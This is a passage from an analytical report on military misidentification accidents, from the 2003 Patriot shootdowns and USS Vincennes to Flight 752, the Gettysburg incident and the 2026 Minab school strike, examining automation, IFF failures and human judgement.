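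The battery had not loaded Mode 1, an unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although Mode 1 would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder. Poor communications may explain why the battery had difficulty getting the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

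The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would tell aircrew when their aircraft could no longer be identified as friendly, but they would not change what a Patriot crew sees when an aircraft fails to answer.

### The Hornet near Karbala

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of the cause.

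The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's official account of the shootdown. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The official summary does not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

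According to Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's study of how its crews had used Patriot, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. There was no missile, and the radar had not misread the jet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had started keeping launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found the Hornet near where the supposed missile should have been.

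In the official account, officers chose to fire because of a wrong label, whereas Hawley writes that the officer in charge had not meant to fire and that a precaution taken to prevent one accident helped cause the next. Hawley's version explains more, and his team had read the inquiry documents, but it is one researcher's reconstruction, published 14 years after the event. Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, does not mention interference or launchers on standby.

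Even if the official version is right, the second battery's report deserved much less trust than it received. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery mistook one in 500 of the campaign's 41,000 sorties for a missile and detected all nine real missile attacks. A single report of a missile would then be right about 10% of the time. If a second battery made its mistakes independently, a report from both would be right about 98% of the time. But if the same interference or the same programmed criteria misled both, the figure would still be about 10%. Officers who see two reports on a screen need to know whether the sources could share a fault.

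The actual error rate was far lower than that. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units in the theatre, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, and two fatal errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. But American units fired on only 11 targets, and two of those (18%) were friendly aircraft. As with the 47 tank reports, a commander deciding whether to fire needs the 18% figure.

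The Board blamed Patriot's accidents on three general weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information for a battery to know what others had identified. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The lack of shared information also affected pilots. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

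The Board wanted operators to have more control. This is sensible, but a person at the console is a weak safeguard if they have learned to agree with the system. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that this knowledge did not reach operators' training. In a 2006 test of improved software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people cannot work fast enough, but he objects to using the same mode where most objects in the sky are friendly.

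The two accidents also led to a decision well above the level of the batteries. After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission, and in Hawley's judgement the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop. Still, a few misidentifications had left the coalition with much less missile defence, even though Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas and probably stopped every one.

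### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made much the same mistake as a Patriot battery with a broken radio link, although it had far more people and equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed the second jet.

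The carrier had just launched strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, which was responsible for the group's air defence, had rejoined it only on 18 December. It had been with the group on seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

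The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. Messages about the aircraft's return went unacknowledged. Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Any aircraft still in the air therefore looked like an enemy.

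Several systems that could have corrected this belief were unreliable. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The radar plane overhead had a radar fault. The ship's IFF also failed intermittently, sometimes showing old returns and sometimes not matching returns to the tracks from the group's shared radar network.

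The watch had also just changed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. An unanswered query is weaker evidence of a threat when the equipment may be faulty. Suppose an officer thinks that a contact is as likely to be a missile as a jet, and that working IFF equipment gets no answer from 2% of friendly jets. The chance that a silent contact is a missile is then 1 / (1 + 0.02), or 98%. If the equipment fails half the time, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. If the equipment does not work at all, the query adds no information and the chance stays at 50%. An officer who wrongly believes that the IFF works will still put it at 98%.

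The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", which was technically correct because the ship's equipment had not identified them. The watch team misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. This step involved no software error, although a working IFF would have prevented the mistake.

The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. In the second jet, the pilot turned on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed about 100 feet from the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

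Almost at once, at 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off an engagement. According to TWZ, people also ignored or did not hear calls to stop. A faster order might not have prevented the second launch, which came within about a minute of the first, but nobody could have known that the cruiser would not launch a third missile.

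The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*) and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

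U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to poor cohesion in the group, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", which in the Navy means subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. It does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but then lists several. The fuller findings make it hard to accept that the equipment played no part, because although a better-trained crew might have discovered that the IFF was failing, the failure still removed the easiest way to recognise the jets.

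One senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. Conventional software caused these faults, but trained classifiers would share the underlying problem. A fault in common software can appear on every ship that runs it, perhaps on the same night, while a tired operator endangers only the aircraft near one ship.

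### The unknown object at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in north-eastern Jordan, killing three US soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. American officials first told reporters that troops may have mistaken it for a US drone returning at about the same time. That would have meant taking an enemy for a friend, the reverse of the errors in Iraq and the Red Sea. A later Army investigation found instead that nobody had assessed an unknown object.

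The two explanations call for different remedies. If troops confused two drones, the base needed a better way to recognise its own, such as a reliable IFF system or a fixed return route. If nobody assessed the object, a better classifier might not have helped. The base would have needed a rule that gave one person a short deadline to resolve each unknown contact, and enough people to carry it out.

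At Tower 22 in Jordan, nobody examined an unidentified object, while on Gettysburg the watch team treated unidentified objects as missiles and fired on them. An order to treat every unknown contact as hostile might have saved the soldiers at Tower 22, but it would have endangered more returning aircraft. The better default depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, how long the crew can wait and whether the crew can respond without shooting. At Tower 22, even an unconfirmed alarm might have sent some soldiers to shelter, and a false one would only have disturbed their sleep.

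The US blamed Iran-backed militias but did not strike Iran itself. On 2 February it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, at seven sites that it said the militias and Iran's Quds Force used. Five days later, an American strike in Baghdad killed a commander of Kataib Hezbollah, one of the militias.

These strikes were retaliation for the soldiers' deaths. Militias had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since October 2023, and the United States had usually responded on a smaller scale or not at all until an attack killed American soldiers. The government would have faced much the same pressure to retaliate if the troops had identified the drone correctly and failed to stop it.

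The failure to identify the drone may still have been one of the causes of the strikes. If troops had recognised it in time to shoot it down or take cover, the attack might have been one more among the 150 and drawn no large response. This is uncertain because the base might have lacked the means to stop the drone or the time to warn everyone. But an identification error can lead to a strategic decision by making an attack deadlier, even when the government correctly identifies the attacker and does not mention the error in its reasons for retaliating.

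### Kuwait in 2026, and why allies did not retaliate

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, reportedly after a Kuwaiti pilot fired on them. All six crew members reportedly survived. More aircraft were lost than in either Patriot accident. If the reports are right, a pilot made the final decision to fire, not an automatic launcher, which suggests that automation may not explain every accident of this kind. A fighter pilot can sometimes fly closer and look at a target, which a missile crew on the ground cannot do. However, the pilot may have relied on a wrong track from the ground, so the mistake may not have begun in the cockpit.

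Neither the British in 2003 nor the Americans in 2026 responded with force, partly because allies do not normally bomb each other over an accident. The same attack by an opponent might have started a war, so it helps to separate the factors that made the difference.

The victim's government had little doubt that the shootdown was accidental. Britain had no reason to think that the United States wanted to destroy a Tornado, and Kuwait depended on American protection. Each pair of countries also faced a common enemy, so it was believable that one had mistaken the other's aircraft for an enemy aircraft or missile. When two countries are already hostile, the government that has lost an aircraft must consider whether the other side is lying when it claims an accident, as happened after airliners were shot down.

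Britain could also check the explanation through its own officers and investigators. A British three-star officer commanded the national contingent at the headquarters in Qatar, and an RAF officer served on the senior staff of the American-led air operations centre. The British and US Army investigators worked in parallel and shared information. The RAF's board obtained witness statements from American as well as British personnel, and wrote that it could not have reconstructed the event so accurately without the US Army's help. An opponent would have had only its own radar recordings and whatever the Americans chose to announce.

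Britain also did not have to decide quickly. The inquiry's summary came out almost 14 months after the accident, and in that time no British commander had to wonder whether the Americans would attack again. A state that suspects a shot is the start of a wider attack may have only minutes before waiting becomes dangerous.

The American and British governments emphasised different causes of the misidentification. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed it to a failure in the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its criteria, its rules of engagement, its crews' training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The difference could have become a public quarrel about blame,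 but on the day both accounts appeared, a British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was responsible and included the Tornado's IFF among the factors.

Three or four accidents between close partners cannot show that allies will always be so patient. Few people died, and both partners wanted the campaign to continue. A mistake that killed hundreds of allied soldiers, or one in an already unpopular war, could lead a government to withdraw its forces or close its bases, even if it never considered retaliating.

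When governments contain an error between themselves, that also does little for the people who have to fly the next mission. After the Gettysburg shooting, accounts the aircrew had shared with squadron mates appeared on social media. Investigators found that the crew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another incident and felt nobody was being held accountable. They had to keep flying past the same ships, and the Navy did not release the investigation for almost a year.

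## Airliners taken for attackers in 1988 and 2020

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. In 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176 people. Both crews were expecting an attack and mistook a passenger aircraft for part of one. Iran did not believe the Americans when they said they had not meant to shoot down an airliner, although Britain believed them when they said the same about its Tornado in 2003.

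Like the friendly-fire accidents, neither case involved modern machine learning, and both are mainly evidence of how crews behave under threat. The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes was 1980s automation. Its radar tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misidentified it. In 2020 the launcher's radar gave a false direction because the crew had not aligned it.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

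By July 1988 Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost eight years, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the warship USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He worked from the Vincennes's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At 06:43 GMT on 3 July, the ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared.

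The ship's radar picked up the airliner at once, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. Following standing instructions, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". At 06:49 the ship began sending radio warnings. A minute later the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on the large display. Iran had bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its revolution.

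At 06:51 the ship told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, provided the ship warned it first. Less had no usable data link, so he could not check the ship's identification of the aircraft. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, held his fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He turned the firing key at 06:54, and two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

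Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew followed the battle.

The airliner never answered the warnings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that the airliner's crew were properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly (*Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation*, 1989). Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Cox, a US Navy historian, adds in *The Fog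 of War* (2018) that the ship sent no warning on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

### A code from another aircraft

The "F-14" label came from a stray IFF reply. Only military aircraft use Mode II, but airliners also use Mode III. The airliner sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight and had no Mode II equipment, but the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

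Fogarty traced this to the supervisor's display, which accepted replies only from a distance that the operator set by hand. The supervisor had set that distance to cover Bandar Abbas. He selected the airliner's symbol as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the symbol moved towards the ship, the display kept accepting replies from the airport. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that morning because of the weather, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor would then have seen its code beside the airliner's symbol.

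The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only the civilian code, Mode III. Another sailor queried the aircraft again and also received only Mode III. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, so no number of these replies could have ruled out an F-14, which the crew believed a single military reply had confirmed.

According to Cox, an officer also had a sailor look for the flight in the airline timetable. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas was in a different time zone.

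### Climbing or descending

In the last minute before firing, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as a fighter might on an attack run. But the tapes show that it was climbing steadily at about 380 knots. Several crew members later reported altitudes far from those on the tapes.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded by Aegis (feet) | Recalled by crew members (feet) |
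|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | About 7,000 |

Some of these memories probably date from after the missiles hit. Thirty-three seconds after impact, Aegis recorded the wreckage falling through 7,800 feet, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered that figure. But this cannot explain what Rogers heard before he fired. Aegis did not record voices inside the ship, so investigators had to rely on memory to establish who reported a descent and when.

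Fogarty's main explanation was stress. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers, was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Navy medical officers called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator called out only the distance and others, expecting a dive, took a count such as 15, 14, 13 for falling altitude.

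The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking them. His console showed the correct altitude, but the large screens he shared with Rogers did not. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting.

The rival explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reused. The Vincennes first gave the airliner number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131, and when the computers matched the two tracks, they kept the Sides's number. In Cox's account, the system then assigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

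Fogarty ruled out a track crossover because no two aircraft had carried number 4131 at the same time, but someone could still have asked about the airliner's old number, 4474. His timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, very close to the false speed that the crew reported. However, that aircraft was 110 miles away, and its distance would have appeared beside its altitude. A swapped number could explain one wrong answer to the captain, but it does not easily explain the reports of a sailor who called out the airliner's decreasing distance mile by mile.

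*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a study of how investigators treated the contradiction, leaves it unresolved. It quotes a draft, later published by Rogers, in which the medical team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people had misread their displays in the same way. The five were listening to the same internal radio circuits, which weakens this objection because they may not have read their displays independently. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was unclear whether those who supported the coordinator had reached their view on their own.

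The officers who reviewed the inquiry also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty believed Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

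Events aboard the Sides, 18 miles away, give Fogarty's view some support. Its captain, David Carlson, saw a climbing aircraft with no fighter radar and correctly decided that it was no threat, although it was also not heading for his ship. According to Cox, Carlson did not tell Rogers because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis cruiser had a better picture.

### The launcher near Tehran

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded Iran's Quds Force. Early on 8 January Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq and prepared for American retaliation. World of Aviation reports that Iran raised its air-defence alert at about 4 a.m. and required the military to approve each airliner's departure. The military cleared Flight 752 at 6:10 a.m. About five minutes after take-off, the Revolutionary Guards fired on it with a Tor-M1, a tracked missile launcher with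 its own radar.

In a first account, published in July 2020, Iran's civil aviation authority said the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, which left every direction wrong by 107 degrees. Binnie (2020) notes that the report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees, while its map gave 56. If 52 degrees was the apparent course, the true course was 305, so an aircraft flying north-west, away from the airport, would have seemed to be heading north-east towards Tehran.

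The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through. The rules required him not to fire without confirmation from the military coordination unit, but he fired anyway, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). A Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The military had known about the flight since at least 6:10, and the operator was short of time partly because nobody had told him about it.

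Iran's final report, published in March 2021, again focused on the operator. Canadian citizens and residents were among the dead, and Canada's government had its own team examine the evidence. The team's report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, concluded that Iran's military command had failed and that the aircraft would have survived if the command had worked properly.

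One disagreement is over how the misalignment went unnoticed. The *Factual Analysis*, which uses a later Iranian figure of 105 degrees, argues that such a large error should have been obvious to the launcher's superiors, because other airliners had left the same airport that morning and the crew had very likely contacted command while identifying them. Iran answered that the crew had moved the launcher only at 4:54 and then left it on standby or inactive for over an hour. The Canadians found this hard to reconcile with an air-defence force on high alert.

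The two sides also differ over what the operator could have known. The Canadian team wrote that the operator of a properly used Tor in good condition should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the same analysis, adds that the military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for Flight 752. Iran did not say whether anyone passed this information to the launcher.

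The Canadians could not inspect the launcher or question its crew, so they based their conclusions about command on normal military practice. Iran had that access but also had a reason to look no further than the operator. Its account still supports part of the Canadian case, because IranWire reports that, according to Iran's investigators, the unit was not responsible for identifying targets and was supposed to act on orders from a central defence unit. If so, the crew should not have been able to fire on their own guess.

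### How expecting an attack produces the error

Rogers had good reasons to expect an attack. American intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle that April. Officers also had in mind the 1987 attack on the Stark, whose crew had failed to treat the attacker as hostile, and Fogarty lists that attack among the influences on the decision to fire.

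The same evidence can support different conclusions, depending on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. To take illustrative figures, suppose an attacker is ten times as likely as an airliner to fly towards a ship and ignore warnings. On a quiet day, an officer might think that one in 100 aircraft from Bandar Abbas is an attacker. After seeing this behaviour, he should raise his estimate to about 9%. During a gun battle, he might start at one in three, and the same behaviour should raise his estimate to about 83%.

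The crew's recent experience may have pushed the starting estimate too high. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor could reasonably conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic centre in the region in one week that July. Ships rarely had to challenge airliners, so the challenges were a poor guide to how many were in the sky.

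Being more suspicious during a battle is rational, but expectation may also affect how people read their instruments. If the coordinator reported a descent because he believed he was watching an F-14, his report partly repeated that belief. Rogers took the report as new evidence, so in that case he counted the F-14 identification twice.

The burden of proof had also shifted to showing that the aircraft was not hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. The airliner could hardly have provided more evidence, since it was already on its assigned route and sending its civilian code.

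The launcher crew near Tehran had even stronger grounds for expecting an attack, because Iran had fired at American bases a few hours earlier. But Iran was still letting airliners take off, so civilian aircraft remained common near the airport no matter how likely an American strike had become. When a government raises its alert level without closing its airspace, its crews become more suspicious while the same civilian traffic continues to fly near them.

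### Iran's reading of the attack and the ceasefire

The US government admitted the shootdown the same day. John Buche, an American diplomat, recalls in ADST's oral history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that he turned on his television to watch the Wimbledon final and found Crowe explaining the mistake.

The first American accounts repeated the crew's errors. Roberts lists three false claims: that the airliner was descending, that it was outside its air corridor, and that the Vincennes was in international waters. Crowe later acknowledged publicly that the ship had been in Iranian waters. According to Cox, the Navy had removed this fact from the published inquiry. Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour. Cox writes that Iranians still believe the shootdown was deliberate.

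The ship's reputation also made an accident harder to believe. Suppose an observer thinks an American captain would deliberately destroy an airliner in one encounter in 10,000 and mistake it for a fighter in one in 1,000. After a shootdown, the observer should think a mistake ten times as likely as a deliberate attack. But if the observer believes a crew with the world's best radar would make that mistake only once in 100,000 encounters, the observer should think a deliberate attack ten times as likely as a mistake. A navy that advertises its equipment as nearly infallible will therefore find it harder to persuade an enemy that the equipment failed.

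Two weeks after the shootdown, on 17 July, Iran accepted a ceasefire resolution that the UN Security Council had passed a year earlier. The fighting formally stopped on 20 August. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side and would kill civilians to end it. The timing is consistent with this view, and President Ali Khamenei's letter accepting the resolution cited the 290 deaths as evidence that the war was spreading.

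Other historians doubt that it made much difference, because Iran was already losing. Iraq had recaptured the Faw peninsula in April and the Majnoon islands in June, was using chemical weapons and had fired missiles at Tehran. The warnings sent to the Vincennes on 30 June and 1 July described Iraqi successes and the expected Iranian response. Iran's supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, justified the ceasefire on military grounds in a private letter to officials that July, which became public in 2006. He cited his commanders' view that victory was years away and would require weapons Iran could not obtain.

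The private letter is better evidence of Khomeini's reasons than Khamenei's letter to the UN, which was also meant to influence foreign governments. Iran would probably have had to accept a ceasefire before long, but the shootdown may have brought it forward by strengthening leaders who already wanted to stop or by letting them present defeat as a refusal to let more civilians die. If so, Iran's belief that the attack was deliberate helped end the fighting. A government with better prospects on the battlefield might have responded to the same belief by retaliating.

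The dispute over responsibility lasted for years. ICAO's Council met in extraordinary session on 13 and 14 July at Iran's request and considered the findings of the resulting investigation in December. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House called the shootdown an accident that ultimately resulted from the Iran-Iraq War. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

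### Three days of denial

Iran denied shooting down Flight 752 for three days, and its officials blamed a technical fault. On 9 January Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile and that the attack might well have been unintentional. Iran admitted shooting down the airliner on 11 January, saying that its forces had mistaken it for an American missile, as WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) recounts.

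Canada was ready to believe that the 2020 shootdown was a mistake before Iran admitted it, whereas in 1988 Iran rejected an American admission made within hours. Each government's existing beliefs mattered more than the speed of the admission. American and Iranian forces were fighting each other in 1988, so a deliberate attack seemed plausible to Iran's government. In 2020 Iran had no obvious motive to destroy an airliner leaving Tehran with mostly Iranian citizens aboard.

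The shootdown did not cause the pause between Iran and the United States. President Trump said on 8 January that Iran appeared to be standing down, before either government had publicly explained the crash. The shootdown's main political effect was inside Iran, where huge crowds had mourned Soleimani a few days earlier. After the admission, protesters in Tehran and other cities, angry about the lie as well as the deaths, called their leaders liars and demanded that Khamenei, by then supreme leader, resign.

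The denial also weakened Iran's claim that the shootdown was an accident. In May 2021 an Ontario judge, who heard only the families' side because Iran did not contest the case, ruled that Iran had probably shot the airliner down deliberately. A month later Canada's forensic team found no evidence of premeditation, though it did not have access to Iran's military records.

Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 over the 2020 shootdown. They relied on a 1971 treaty that requires states to prevent and prosecute the intentional destruction of civilian aircraft, so the missile operator's intent matters to the case. He clearly meant to fire, but he may not have known that his target was an airliner. In January 2024 the four governments opened a separate case at the International Civil Aviation Organization over the use of weapons against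 a civilian aircraft in flight.

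## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target data still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. This wrong label had been in American records for about nine years, whereas the crews that shot down the two airliners had only minutes to check what they thought they saw.

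Unlike the air-defence accidents, this attack involved modern AI software, the Maven Smart System. How much the software contributed is disputed, and as of late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its inquiry. The fullest inside account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on anonymous interviews with officials directly involved in the inquiry. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

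### A school still listed as a naval facility

The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site was originally part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). Commercial satellite images show that builders put up walls and entrances to separate the school from the base, and they seem to have finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground.

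*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published in the Business Standard, found that the school had advertised itself online for years. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. By 2026 it had 403 pupils.

In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst logged remarks about the changes, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the playground had appeared. The military would then have had an image of a school labelled as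 a naval facility, and newer photographs alone would not have solved the problem, because somebody still had to look at the picture again and change the label.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the main one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

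Labels like these become wrong as they age. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database change their use each year and nobody updates the entries. The share of wrong labels after n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 7% after seven years and 18% after 20. A list of 1,000 targets based on seven-year-old entries would include about 70 sites that had changed. Most of these would be empty buildings or warehouses rather than schools, and staff probably check important targets more often. Still, errors would build up even if analysts had read all the original images correctly.

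The mistake is easier to make when only part of a compound changes. The Guards' navy kept buildings next door, so an analyst who confirmed that the base still existed could reasonably have left its entry unchanged. The analyst would have had to check each building on the old site separately to find the error.

### From the database to the first-day list

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the inquiry told reporters that this shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guards' navy was a high priority because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

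Staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, and the site came out of this process as a recommended target for the first day. The published account does not make clear whether the software ranked the site or a planner selected it on the screen.

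In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. Part of the task was to decide how each target served the aims of the operation, so the hours saved were not necessarily hours of checking. But people who spend hours on a list also look at photographs, ask colleagues and have second thoughts. Staff who get the list in minutes have to set aside time for this.

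Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the large language model that Anthropic supplied for use inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven itself could suggest and rank targets. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude produced about Minab.

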